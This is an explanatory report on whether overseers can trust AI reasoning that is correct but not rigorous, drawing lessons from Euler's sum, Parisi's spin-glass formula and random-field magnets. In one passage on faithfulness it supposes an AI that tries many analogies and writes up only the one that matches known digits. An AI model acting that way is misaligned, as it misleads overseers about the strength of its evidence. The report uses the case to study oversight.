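# Should overseers trust AI reasoning that is correct but not rigorous? Lessons from physics-style mathematics

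## The question and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety, an overseer is the person, team or weaker AI system that must decide whether to accept and act on an AI's output. Some outputs are easy to judge because a test settles the matter, such as running a program to see whether it works. Others are harder to judge because the argument for the conclusion relies on an analogy with a solved problem, or on a calculation whose steps nobody has justified. The overseer must then decide what to do with a conclusion that may well be right but has no proof.

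Mathematicians and physicists call an argument heuristic if it gives grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, for example by analogy, approximation or pattern. Physicists have used such arguments to reach mathematical results well ahead of any proof. According to *Physical Intuition From Physics Experience*, a physicist's blog post, Edward Witten won one of the highest honours in mathematics for work on knots that drew on ideas from physics rather than rigorous proof. Mathematicians proved some heuristic results decades later, and others turned out to be false. AI systems now offer heuristic arguments too, so this record is evidence about how far to trust them.

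Polya (1954), in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, distinguished "demonstrative" reasoning, which is safe and final, from "plausible" reasoning, which is hazardous and provisional. Logic supplies fixed standards for demonstrative reasoning, but Polya wrote that the standards for plausible reasoning are fluid and that it has no theory comparable to logic. The alignment paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes heuristic reasoning as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusion.

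### Euler's sum

A calculation from 1735 shows how such an argument works. The Italian mathematician Pietro Mengoli had asked in 1650 for the exact value of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + …,

the sum of the reciprocals of the squares. Jakob Bernoulli of Basel tried and failed, and asked in print for anyone who succeeded to tell him, as Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes*, recount. That the sum is finite was clear. The term 1/k² never exceeds 2/(k(k+1)), and those larger terms add up to exactly 2.

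The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler found the value, π²/6, by treating the sine function as if it were a polynomial. Euler, in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, gave more than one version. The shortest goes like this:

1. A polynomial whose constant term is 1 is a product of simple factors, one for each root. For instance, 1 − 3x + 2x² is zero at x = 1 and x = 1/2, and it equals (1 − x)(1 − 2x).
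2. The sine function has an infinite series, sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. Dividing by x gives 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which is zero at π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on.
3. Treat this series as a polynomial of infinite degree, and pair the factor for each root with the factor for its negative. The series should then equal (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)….
4. Multiply out the product. The coefficient of x² is −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), while in the series it is −1/6. Setting the two equal gives π²/6 for the sum.

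Step 3 applies the rule about factors to the sine, but that rule is a theorem about polynomials, and the sine is not a polynomial. Polya says that in strict logic the step was "an outright fallacy".

The same step fails if we multiply the series in step 2 by e^(−x²), a function that is never zero. The new function has exactly the same roots as the old one, but its series begins 1 − (7/6)x². Steps 3 and 4 now give 7π²/6, or about 11.5, for a sum that cannot exceed 2. The wording of the argument is the same in both cases, but the original works because the sine needs no extra factor of this kind, which Euler had not established in 1735. In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass proved the general theorem on writing functions as products over their roots, with the extra factor included.

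Euler did have other reasons for confidence. The series converges so slowly that after a thousand terms the running total is still wrong in the third decimal place, but he had worked out its value by other means. Siu's *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning* gives the figure as 1.64493406684822643647. Euler multiplied this by six, took the square root, and got π, correct to all eighteen decimals he printed. Such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is not a proof.

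Euler also tried the method on a problem with a known answer. For the equation 1 − sin x = 0, the method gives 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, a series that Leibniz had already summed. Euler took this as "a great confirmation" and concluded that nobody needed to doubt the method's other results.

Euler's friend Daniel Bernoulli, Jakob's nephew, accepted the value but questioned how Euler had reached it, according to Hassler and Hosseinkouchack. One objection, which Polya describes, was that Euler had not ruled out further roots of the sine among the complex numbers. Euler later answered that objection. In 1743 he also published a different proof, which uses the series for the inverse sine instead of an infinite product. The historian of mathematics Ed Sandifer judges that this second proof needs only a few routine additions to meet modern standards.

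### Proofs, checks and explanations

A rigorous proof is an argument whose every step follows from stated assumptions, to the standard that mathematicians accept. That standard matters because, in practice, proofs leave things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* cites the philosopher Don Fallis, who defines the basic steps of a proof as those that the mathematical community accepts without further argument. Fallis also holds that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with gaps that no one has ever bridged.

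A formal proof removes that latitude because its author writes it in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers found gaps in established proofs of the prime number theorem, the four colour theorem and the Jordan curve theorem when they translated them into such languages. They filled the gaps, and all three theorems still held. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

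An external check is a test of a conclusion that does not depend on the argument for it, such as a separate calculation or an experiment. Euler's decimals are an example, since he could have computed them without treating the sine as a product. The Leibniz series instead tests the method on another problem, and would have come out just as well if Euler had made an arithmetic mistake in getting π²/6. Vetting is the wider term for any process that confirms or refutes a conclusion. For Euler's sum, it included the decimals, the objections and the proof of 1743.

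Reasoning is legible if the overseer can follow it and find errors in it. Euler's was legible, since Bernoulli could identify the step that might fail. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Euler promised faithfulness when he said he would set out "everything in the order in which I have made use of it". Polya, writing for students, admitted that nobody really knows how most discoveries happened, so he would make up "a likely story" of how they could have. Such a story can be fully legible and teach a great deal without being faithful.

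A rigorous proof is valid however its author found it, so it hardly matters whether the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the author reached the result. It matters more for a heuristic argument, because the strength of the argument depends partly on how the conclusion was chosen. Suppose an AI tries two hundred analogies, keeps the one whose answer agrees with the first three known digits, and writes up only that one. An overseer could follow every line and would still overrate the agreement, because the write-up leaves out the other attempts.

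### Right answers and good arguments

An argument can be unsound even when its conclusion is true. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and every step follows. Euler's derivation of 1735, taken as a proof, is unsound, but its conclusion is true, and his proof of 1743, with the routine details filled in, is a sound argument for the same conclusion.

Cases like the derivation of 1735 also occurred in the twentieth century. Dehn's lemma, a basic result about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, appeared in 1910 with a faulty proof. Jaffe and Quinn (1993) note in *Theoretical Mathematics* that Papakyriakopoulos gave a correct proof only in 1957. Although the lemma was true, for much of the intervening time nobody was justified in asserting it.

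An unsound argument can lead to a false conclusion, as the 7π²/6 calculation does. Polya gives a smaller example under the heading "Dangers of analogy". The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has a definite, nonzero value. If we double every term and collect the terms with the same denominator, we get the original series back, so the value seems to equal twice itself. The error is in assuming that rearranging the terms leaves the total unchanged, which is true of finite sums but not of this infinite one.

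The remaining case is a sound argument for a false conclusion. No proof fits this description, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a falsehood. Heuristic arguments need a looser standard, so this report counts one as sound if its evidence is genuine and its author claims no more than the evidence supports. An argument can meet that standard and still have a false conclusion. In 1919 Polya counted the prime factors of whole numbers, with repeats, so that 12 = 2·2·3 has three. *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (Baker, 2024) reports that at every point up to 1,500 he found that at least half the numbers so far had an odd count, and that he published the pattern as a conjecture. In 1958 C. Brian Haselgrove proved that the pattern must fail somewhere. It first fails at 906,150,257.

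The amount of support those 1,500 cases ever gave is disputed. Baker argued in 2007 that they gave none, because every number anyone can check is small and small numbers are unrepresentative. He has since changed his mind, and now argues that small numbers are unusually varied and many of them are boundary cases, so a general claim that survives them has passed a severe test. However, Polya's conjecture passed that test even though it is false.

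### Deciding before anyone knows

People can call reasoning "correct but not rigorous" only in hindsight. An overseer with a new derivation doesn't know whether it resembles the sine or the sine multiplied by e^(−x²). The overseer can do four things with it.

The overseer can accept the conclusion and act on it, or accept it provisionally with a label telling later users that it has no proof. The overseer can also hold off and demand a check, such as a calculation, an experiment or a proof, or reject the conclusion. Rejection has a drawback too, because a rule of rejecting everything unproved would have thrown out the correct value π²/6 in 1735.

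The choice is easy for Euler's sum because checking the answer took little effort relative to its value. Physicists often work this way. Jaffe and Quinn write that Richard Feynman was satisfied to test a mathematical statement on a few well-chosen cases. The choice is harder when no such test exists or when it would come too late. For example, an AI might argue, by analogy with smaller systems, that a training method will keep a much larger system honest in situations nobody has yet produced. The overseer would have nothing like the eighteen decimals of Euler's sum to check that claim against. The choice then depends on how bad it would be to act on a wrong answer, how easily the overseer could undo the action, and how much is lost by waiting.

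### What it means to trust an argument

People who disagree about whether to trust a heuristic argument sometimes mean different things by "trust". One meaning is believing the conclusion. By the end of 1735, anyone who had seen that the decimals matched had excellent reason to believe that the sum was π²/6, and that reason didn't depend on Euler's argument from the sine. Bernoulli could consistently accept the value and fault the argument.

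Relying on the method again requires more justification. Siu calls the Leibniz series a "partial confirmation" because a method's other results become more credible when it gives one result known to be right, even if the method itself remains questionable. This is reasonable, but Euler went too far when he said that no doubt should remain, as the 7π²/6 calculation shows. The method works for some functions and fails for others, so repeated success with the sine is little evidence that it will work for the next function. The replica method in statistical physics has likewise given both a wrong answer and a right one.

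*Physical Intuition From Physics Experience* gives a modern example of borrowing a method. A speaker explained a result about particle energies by comparing them to coupled oscillators, such as two pendulums joined by a spring, whose frequencies move further apart once they are linked. The comparison was a good guide because the equations in the two problems were similar enough, but it would have misled if they had differed in some important way. The speaker had also done the calculation, so the conclusion did not depend on the analogy alone.

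Building further work on a result is the most demanding of the three, because an error spreads to later work. For example, the chance that two large whole numbers picked at random share no common factor is 1 divided by Euler's sum, or about 61 per cent. Someone who used 7π²/6 for the sum instead would get about 9 per cent and might have no reason to recheck it. The danger also grows with the number of doubtful results. Jaffe and Quinn argue that even a small share of serious errors in the published literature would force mathematicians to spend far more time checking what they now take on trust. An overseer might sensibly believe an AI's answer because of a numerical check and still refuse to let a hundred later calculations depend on the reasoning behind it.

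## Spin glasses: one method, a wrong answer and a right one

The replica method is a technique from statistical physics, which derives a material's behaviour from that of its many small parts. In 1975 the method gave a wrong answer to a problem about disordered magnets. In 1979 the physicist Giorgio Parisi used it to get the right answer by changing one assumption, though the change made the derivation even harder to justify. Mathematicians didn't prove his answer until the 2000s, so for more than twenty years physicists had to judge it by other means.

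### The model

A spin glass is a magnetic alloy such as gold with a few per cent of iron. Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, called a spin. In pure iron, two neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, so at low temperature they line up. In the alloy, the iron atoms sit at random distances from each other and the interaction between spins changes sign with distance, so some pairs have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. Experiments in 1972 suggested that these alloys go through a true phase transition on cooling, as Sherrington and Kirkpatrick recall in *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025). Below the transition temperature, each spin is frozen in a direction that looks random.

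The interactions often conflict, which physicists call frustration. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, compares this to a seating plan in which John wants to sit with Fred, and Fred with Bob, but John and Bob hate sharing a table.

In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed a model of these alloys and analysed it with the replica method. David Sherrington wanted to test their assumptions, so he devised a simpler model that he expected to solve exactly, and worked on it with Scott Kirkpatrick. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model distance plays no part, and every spin interacts with every other. There are N spins, and each spin σᵢ is either +1 or −1. Each pair has a coupling gᵢⱼ, drawn once from the standard bell curve and then fixed. The energy of an arrangement is

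H = −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j.

The energy is lower when spins with a positive coupling agree and spins with a negative coupling differ. The factor 1/√N keeps the energy per spin finite as N grows. An external magnetic field of strength h adds the term −hΣσᵢ.

At temperature T, an arrangement occurs with probability proportional to e^(−H/T). The sum of these weights over all 2^N arrangements is the partition function, Z. The free energy per spin is

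f = −(T/N) × (average of log Z),

where the average runs over the random couplings. The problem is to find the limit of f as N grows, because the other bulk properties follow from it. The entropy, for instance, is minus the slope of f as the temperature rises, and at zero temperature f is the lowest possible energy per spin.

### The replica method

The logarithm makes the average of log Z hard to compute. Averaging Z is easy, but a few rare samples with an enormous Z can dominate that average, whereas the average of log Z describes a typical sample. The replica method avoids averaging the logarithm directly, and it has five steps.

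1. Rewrite the logarithm as a power. For any positive Z, log Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero. With Z = 10 and n = 0.001 the expression gives 2.305, and log 10 is 2.303.
2. Find the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n. Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the system, or replicas, that share the same couplings. Averaging over the couplings leaves a formula that depends only on how alike the copies are. The measure of likeness is the overlap Qₐᵦ, the average over all spins of the product of a spin's values in copies a and b. It is 1 for identical copies and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average of Zⁿ then becomes an integral of e^(−NF(Q)) over all n(n − 1)/2 overlaps, for an explicit function F.
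3. Let N go to infinity. The lowest value of F then dominates the integral, so it is enough to find the minimum.
4. Take the resulting formula, derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assume that it also holds for fractions, down to n = 0.
5. Choose a form for the table of overlaps Q, because nobody can search all possible tables.

The first two steps are sound. Step 3 takes the limits in the wrong order, since the free energy requires n to reach zero for each N before N grows. Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues admit in *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014), notes from Parisi's lectures, that the calculation would be impossible in the right order, so they exchange the limits "blindly". The order can change the result. For example, nN/(1 + nN) goes to 0 if n shrinks first and to 1 if N grows first.

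Step 4 can fail too, because a function's values at the positive whole numbers do not determine its values elsewhere. In his slides *On the replica approach for statistical mechanics of random system*, Parisi gives a function that equals zero for every n above 1/2 and (n − 1/2)⁵ below it. Anyone who knew only its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on would guess that it was zero everywhere, but at n = 0 it is −1/32. The free energy can switch from one formula to another like this only when the number of spins, N, becomes infinite, which is why step 4 is riskier after step 3.

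Step 5 has a stranger difficulty. When n is 1/2, the number of overlaps, n(n − 1)/2, is −1/8, and it's unclear what it means to minimize over −1/8 variables. Parisi writes in his Nobel lecture that "we are cheating" and that physicists often do illegal manipulations in the hope that the results will be correct.

### The 1975 solution and its negative entropy

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of copies has the same overlap, q. Physicists call this replica symmetry. It was the natural choice, since the copies are interchangeable and nothing in the problem distinguishes one pair from another. With no external field it gives

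f = −(1 − q)²/(4T) − T × average of log(2 cosh(z√q/T)),

where z follows the standard bell curve and q must equal the average of tanh²(z√q/T).

The same approach gives the known answer for how the eigenvalues of a large symmetric random matrix are distributed. Morone and colleagues exchange the limits, treat all copies alike, and get the semicircle law, which other methods confirm. The symmetric formula is also right for the magnet at high temperature. Above T = 1 the only solution is q = 0, and f is −1/(4T) − T log 2. According to Chatterjee's *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026), Michael Aizenman, Joel Lebowitz and David Ruelle proved this in 1987.

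The trouble comes at low temperature. Near T = 0 the formula reduces to

f ≈ −√(2/π) + T/(2π).

The lowest energy per spin is therefore −√(2/π), or −0.798, and the entropy at zero temperature is −1/(2π), or −0.159. (Morone and colleagues give the same exact expression but round it to −0.17.)

Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that the system effectively occupies. The system must occupy at least one, so its entropy cannot be negative. A hundred spins with an entropy of −0.159 each would occupy about a ten-millionth of an arrangement. Physicists could see that this was wrong without an experiment or a rival theory, and Sherrington and Kirkpatrick reported the problem themselves in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975). An earlier draft had "Exactly Solvable" in its title, as Guerra (2004) notes in *Mathematical aspects of mean field spin glass theory*.

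Physicists got this warning partly by luck. Edwards and Anderson had used spins that can point in any direction. Negative entropy is a familiar defect of classical models with such continuous variables, as Sherrington explains in Physics Today's *Parisi shares Nobel Prize for breakthroughs in understanding disordered systems*, so it would have alarmed nobody there. Sherrington switched to two-valued spins, for which negative entropy is impossible, to simplify the calculation.

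The warning also appeared at only some of the temperatures where the solution was wrong. The formula gives an entropy of 0.44 at T = 1, so over a range of temperatures just below that, the solution was wrong but its entropy looked normal.

In 1978 Kirkpatrick and Sherrington provided an external check by estimating the lowest energy with a computer simulation. *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022) gives their result as −0.76, and Parisi's *Replica and all that*, another set of slides, gives it as −0.77, both with an uncertainty of 0.01. On either figure, −0.798 was too low by about three times the uncertainty or more.

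### Finding the faulty assumption

Neither the entropy nor the simulation showed whether the error came from the exchange of limits, the continuation to n = 0 or the assumption of equal overlaps. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless identified the failed step in 1978 by testing whether the symmetric solution was a minimum.

A function can be symmetric in its variables and still have its lowest point where they differ. An example is g(x, y) = (x + y)² + (x − y)⁴ − 2(x − y)². On the line x = y its lowest value is 0, at the origin, but at (1/2, −1/2) it falls to −1. A search along x = y would miss that point. The curvature at the origin shows that the origin is not the minimum, because g curves upwards along the line and downwards at right angles to it.

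De Almeida and Thouless computed the curvature of F in every direction around the symmetric solution and continued the result to n = 0. No direction curves downwards as long as

(1/T²) × average of sech⁴((z√q + h)/T) ≤ 1,

where sech is 1/cosh. Without an external field, this condition fails at every temperature below 1. It therefore condemned the 1975 solution even where the entropy was positive. With a field, the points where the two sides are equal form a boundary between stable and unstable solutions, now known as the de Almeida-Thouless line.

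The test was itself heuristic, since it relied on the same doubtful notion of a minimum at n = 0. Still, it pointed to one assumption and suggested keeping the rest of the method and looking for a less symmetric table of overlaps. It did not determine which table to use, and the number of possibilities was enormous.

The first repairs failed. Blandin and colleagues divided the copies into pairs, with one overlap inside a pair and another between pairs. This halved the negative entropy but left the energy at −0.798. Parisi tried groups of m copies, which divided the negative entropy by m. As m grew without limit, the entropy rose to zero, as it should, but the energy still did not change. De Dominicis and Garel studied the same limit in *A solution of Sherrington Kirkpatrick model for Ising spin glass with physically acceptable entropy* (1979). Other low-temperature properties of that solution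 disagreed with the simulations, so removing the negative entropy was not enough to make the solution correct.

### Parisi's scheme of 1979

Parisi presented the unsatisfactory result on a poster at a workshop in Trieste in March 1979. A colleague, Mistura, told him it was nonsense because he was maximising the free energy over some parameters and minimising it over others, when he should have minimised over all of them. Parisi decided to maximise over all of them instead, and the best group size then came out between 0 and 1. Taken literally, a group size of one half would mean dividing n copies into 2n groups of half a copy each.

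Parisi conceded that this was crazy, but chose to check the numbers first and leave the meaning for later. The energy came out at −0.765 and the entropy at −0.01. The obvious next move was to divide each group into smaller groups, with a new overlap at each level, and to keep going. In the limit the table of overlaps turns into a function q(x), with x running from 0 to 1. Parisi's slides give the figures for each stage:

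| Assumption about the copies | Entropy at T = 0 | Energy at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs alike (1975) | −0.159 | −0.798 |
| Groups of m copies, m whole and growing without limit | 0 | −0.798 |
| Groups of m copies, m between 0 and 1 | −0.01 | −0.765 |
| Groups within groups, repeated without end | 0 | −0.7633 |

The final formula contains no fractional copies. With no external field, f is the maximum over all functions q(x) of

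−(1/4T)[1 + ∫q(x)²dx − 2q(1)] − Tφ(0, 0).

Here φ(x, y) starts from log(2 cosh(y/T)) at x = 1, and its values for smaller x follow from the differential equation

∂φ/∂x = −½ q′(x)[∂²φ/∂y² + x(∂φ/∂y)²].

If q(x) is constant, the first bracket becomes (1 − q)², as in the 1975 formula.

The 1978 simulation supported breaking the symmetry, but its uncertainty of 0.01 was too large to distinguish −0.765 from −0.7633. The argument for breaking it infinitely many times came from the entropy, which reached zero only in that limit, and from the stability test. In that test, a single level of grouping made the worst downward curvature nine times smaller near T = 1, and later work found no downward curvature with infinitely many levels.

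Parisi had submitted the one-level version to *Physics Letters A*, with a closing remark that repeating the division infinitely many times would give the exact solution. As Parisi recalls it, the referee replied that the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable, so the paper could be published. The referee wanted the closing remark removed, calling it "not worth the paper on which it is written". Parisi laughed because he had already done the longer calculation.

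The referee's report was mostly sensible. A check supported the numbers but nothing justified the derivation, so the referee let the journal publish the numbers without endorsing the derivation. The closing remark had neither a check nor a justification, yet it was the part that turned out to be exactly right. Removing it might have delayed the solution if Parisi had not already been working on it.

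In 1983 Parisi worked out what q(x) meant. At low temperature the model has infinitely many distinct equilibrium states, and x is the probability that two copies of the system, drawn independently, have an overlap of at most q. A probability lies between 0 and 1, which explained why the strange group sizes had to as well. Parisi and colleagues then derived further predictions, including that the states are ultrametric, meaning that they form a tree in which the overlap of two states depends only on where their branches meet. Parisi at first thought these results were nonsense and that the theory must therefore be wrong.

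By the early 1990s, simulations of the model agreed with the theory, but the true table of overlaps might have been even more complicated than the theory's. Guerra writes that until a few years before 2004, nobody knew whether the formula was exact or only a very good approximation. Numerical agreement could not easily settle which it was.

### A proof by another route

The proof came from interpolation, a different method that uses no fractional copies. To compare two random systems, a mathematician mixes them in proportions set by a number t and tracks how the average of log Z changes as t moves from 0 to 1. If the average only falls or only rises, its value for one system bounds its value for the other.

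Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli first used the idea to compare one large system with two separate smaller ones. They showed that f converges to a limit as N grows. Until then, Parisi's formula had given a value for a limit that nobody had proved to exist.

Guerra then compared the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with a simpler random system that has Parisi's groups within groups built into it. The simpler system is easy to solve, and the comparison shows that, for every choice of q(x), the true free energy is at least the value Parisi's formula gives. This explained the odd instruction to maximise, because every choice gives a lower bound and the largest bound is the best. The 1975 solution is one of these choices, so its lowest energy of −0.798 is a correct lower bound. The true value is about −0.763.

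A lower bound leaves open whether the true value is higher, but Guerra's calculation also gave an explicit expression for the gap. Within months the French mathematician Michel Talagrand showed that the gap vanishes as N grows, which proved that Parisi's formula is exact. He announced the result in a short note and published the full proof in 2006. The proof studies several copies of the system at once, always a whole number of them, with their overlaps held close to chosen values. It shows that these restrictions don't change the free energy in the limit.

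Dmitry Panchenko proved the tree structure about ten years later. He showed that any system whose overlaps satisfy a set of equations called the Ghirlanda-Guerra identities must be ultrametric. A tiny random change to the energy makes the identities hold and typically leaves the limiting free energy unchanged. His result also led to a second proof of Parisi's formula, one that Parisi considers closer to the physical picture.

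The proofs confirm the conclusion but leave steps 3 and 4 of the original derivation as unjustified as they were in 1975. Parisi wrote in his Nobel lecture that nobody could yet turn the replica calculation into a proof, and he suspected that doing so would take deep theorems that mathematicians have yet to find. The derivation still helped the mathematicians, because Guerra needed Parisi's formula to know which simpler system to compare with the real one.

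### What is proved and what is still disputed

Chatterjee lists four predictions that physicists made about the model without proof. The formula for the free energy is now a theorem. The tree structure is a theorem wherever the Ghirlanda-Guerra identities hold. Physicists also predicted that the system divides into infinitely many states whose weights follow a particular probability law. Talagrand proved a version of this, assuming the same identities and a further condition on the largest overlap.

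The remaining prediction, the exact boundary where replica symmetry breaks, took longest to prove. Toninelli proved in 2002 that symmetry fails where de Almeida and Thouless predicted. It remained open whether symmetry holds everywhere on the stable side of their line until Lopatto (2026) proved that it does in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. *Markov Chains Approximate Message Passing* (2025) describes this as closing a long-standing open problem. Lopatto acknowledges using large language models to suggest arguments, help with the writing and code simulations to check the results.

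The formula's success with one model has not made it safe to apply to others. In *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula*, Mourrat discusses a model with two groups of spins in which only spins from different groups interact. Mathematicians can show that the natural ways of extending Parisi's formula to this model all give wrong values, even though the change to the model looks small. As of October 2025, nobody knew the right value, or even whether the free energy converges to a limit. Physicists already had reason to be cautious about formal calculations in disordered magnets, because an earlier derivation by Parisi and Nicolas Sourlas for magnets in random fields had failed.

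Real alloys are harder to analyze, because their atoms occupy three-dimensional space and distance matters. Parisi holds that simulations in three or more dimensions, without a magnetic field, agree in detail with the theory's qualitative predictions. Others disagree about what the low-temperature state is. The rival "droplet" account has only two equilibrium states, each the other with every spin reversed, and no tree. *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (2026) sets out four such accounts and examines which one is correct. Measurements on real materials help but are not enough to settle the question. *On the nature of the spin glass transition* (2025) proposes another mechanism, which it describes as absent from the earlier accounts.

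The dispute extends to the de Almeida-Thouless line. *Chaos picture of spin glasses* (2026) cites one paper with evidence that the transition disappears below six dimensions and a 2025 paper with evidence that it survives there. Less has been proved about the Edwards-Anderson model than about the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and Chatterjee writes that many basic questions about the Edwards-Anderson model's structure remain open. Talagrand's theorem has no counterpart in three dimensions, so physicists still have to weigh simulations against analogies with the solved model.

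## Random-field magnets: a formal derivation that failed

Parisi's 1979 spin-glass formula was right, although nobody could justify his derivation. In the same year, Parisi and Nicolas Sourlas published a derivation about another disordered magnet. This derivation looked far more secure, but one of its main consequences was false.

The magnet is the random-field Ising model. Each spin sits at a point of a regular grid and is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy is

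H = −J Σ sₓsᵧ − Σ hₓsₓ,

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all sites. J is positive, so neighbours always have lower energy when they agree, unlike in a spin glass. The disorder is in hₓ, a magnetic field at each site that is drawn at random, as likely to point up as down, and then fixed. Its typical size is h.

Without the random fields, a three-dimensional magnet of this kind is ordered at low temperature, meaning that most spins point the same way however large the magnet is. A one-dimensional magnet of this kind is disordered at any temperature above zero. Physicists disagreed for years about whether a three-dimensional magnet stays ordered in a weak random field.

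### The droplet argument

Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma introduced the model in 1975, along with a short argument about order in d dimensions:

1. Start at zero temperature with every spin up, and flip all the spins in a droplet of width L.
2. Only neighbours on opposite sides of the droplet's surface now disagree. The surface has about L^(d−1) such pairs, so the flip costs about J × L^(d−1).
3. The droplet contains L^d random fields, which mostly cancel. The leftover is about the square root of their number, so if it points down, the flip gains about h × L^(d/2).
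4. The gain divided by the cost is therefore about (h/J) × L^(1−d/2).

In three dimensions this ratio shrinks as the droplet grows. If h is a tenth of J, flipping a droplet 100 spins wide lowers the field energy by about 100J but raises the boundary energy by about 10,000J, so large droplets almost never flip and the order survives. In one dimension the ratio grows with L, and long enough stretches will flip. In two dimensions, the borderline case, the ratio is the same at every size. Rychkov (2023), in *Four Lectures on the Random Field Ising Model*, explains that each size then has a small chance of producing a favourable droplet around any given spin. Because there is no limit to the number of sizes, a favourable droplet eventually occurs at one of them and the order is lost.

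*Lower Critical Dimension of the Random-Field Ising Model* (Imbrie, 1984) describes two gaps in the argument. First, the argument considers one droplet at a time. In three dimensions the chance that a particular droplet flips falls roughly like e^(−L), but the number of possible droplet surfaces grows roughly like e^(L²), so some might flip anyway. Second, the argument assumes that the droplet has no smaller droplets inside it. That is only safe if the magnet is ordered, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Shortly before Imbrie's paper, one physicist had argued that droplets within droplets destroy the order in three dimensions.

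### Two dimensions fewer

In 1976 Imry and Ma, working with Amnon Aharony, obtained a result that conflicted with their earlier argument. They used perturbation theory, which writes an answer as a series in powers of the interaction strength, with a set of integrals for each power. They kept only the integrals that matter most near the transition between order and disorder. For every power, these integrals gave the same result as the ordinary Ising model in two fewer dimensions.

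The simplest integral shows where the two comes from. In the ordinary model, ripples of wavenumber p contribute 1/(p² + m²), where m is small near the transition. A random field pushes each ripple by an amount proportional to 1/(p² + m²), and averaging the square of that push gives 1/(p² + m²)². The two are related by

∫ 1/(p² + m²)² over d dimensions = π × ∫ 1/(p² + m²) over d − 2 dimensions,

which is exact whenever the integrals converge. For d = 3, both sides equal π²/m.

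Physicists call this dimensional reduction. It implies that the two models have the same critical exponents, the numbers that describe how quantities such as the range of correlations change near the transition. The ordinary model has no transition in one dimension, so the random-field model should have none in three.

Parisi and Sourlas (1979), in *Random Magnetic Fields, Supersymmetry and Negative Dimensions*, found a reason for the pattern. In outline:

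1. Replace the spins by a smooth quantity φ. At zero temperature, φ solves an equation that balances the random field against the forces inside the magnet.
2. Turn the average over random fields into an average over solutions φ. This change of variables introduces a determinant.
3. Write the determinant as an integral over anticommuting variables, for which ab = −ba.
4. The complete formula then has a supersymmetry. It stays the same under rotations that mix the ordinary directions of space with the anticommuting ones. In the integrals the anticommuting directions count as −2 dimensions, which leaves d − 2.

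Their abstract opens with the words "We prove the equivalence".

### Why the longer argument looked stronger

The droplet argument takes a few lines and compares rough sizes. Dimensional reduction held at every order of a systematic calculation, and a symmetry explained it. The method also had an excellent record. Expansions of this type start from the dimension where a simple theory becomes exact, which is four for the ordinary model and six for the random-field one. Fisher, Grinstein and Khurana (1988), in *Theory of Random Magnets*, recall that for magnets without disorder these expansions give accurate exponents even in three dimensions. By 1984 there was also a rigorous version of dimensional reduction. Imry had meanwhile pointed out that the droplet argument showed only that order needs more than two dimensions, since something else could still destroy it in three.

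However, the two derivations of dimensional reduction supported each other less than they seemed to. The supersymmetry explained why the terms of the series matched, but neither derivation allowed for the equation for φ having several solutions. A magnet that never orders is physically possible, unlike the negative entropy of the 1975 spin-glass solution, so the only sign of an error was the prediction's disagreement with the droplet argument.

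Experiments did not settle the matter. Physicists had a good test material in iron fluoride with some of the iron replaced by zinc, which behaves like a random-field magnet when placed in a uniform magnetic field. Samples cooled in the field showed no long-range order, while samples cooled before the field was applied kept the order they already had. This happened in both two and three dimensions, so nobody could tell which procedure produced the true equilibrium. In July 1983, Physics Today's *Random magnetic fields reduce critical dimensionality* reported that neither theory nor experiment had given a conclusive answer. Fisher and colleagues later explained that the width of the ordered regions grows only roughly as the logarithm of time. Each tenfold increase in waiting time adds about the same small amount to the width, so no practical experiment could run long enough to reach equilibrium.

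### Imbrie's proof

In October 1984, John Imbrie announced a proof that the three-dimensional magnet is ordered at zero temperature in a weak random field. He considered the lowest-energy arrangement of spins in a cube of any size, with the spins just outside the cube fixed to point up. He proved that the chance of any given spin in the cube pointing down is at most e^(−C/ε²), where ε is the strength of the random field and C is the same for every cube. The magnet is therefore ordered, meaning that the spins at the boundary influence the centre of the cube however large it is.

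The proof fills both gaps in the droplet argument. To handle droplets within droplets, Imbrie wrote the lowest energy exactly as a sum of contributions from all possible droplet surfaces. Each contribution depends only on nearby fields, and the formula holds whether or not the magnet is ordered. He then worked from small surfaces up to large ones, using bounds on the smaller surfaces to control what happens inside the larger. To handle the huge number of surfaces, he built on work by other researchers who had grouped surfaces that almost coincide. Such surfaces enclose nearly the same fields, so they are not separate chances to flip.

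The central estimate depends on the surface's area squared divided by the volume inside it. For a droplet of width L in three dimensions, this ratio scales as L⁴/L³ = L. Imry and Ma had made the same comparison, between the energy needed to create the surface and the energy gained from the random field. The proof thus supported their reasoning as well as their conclusion, whereas the proof of Parisi's spin-glass formula did not justify his derivation.

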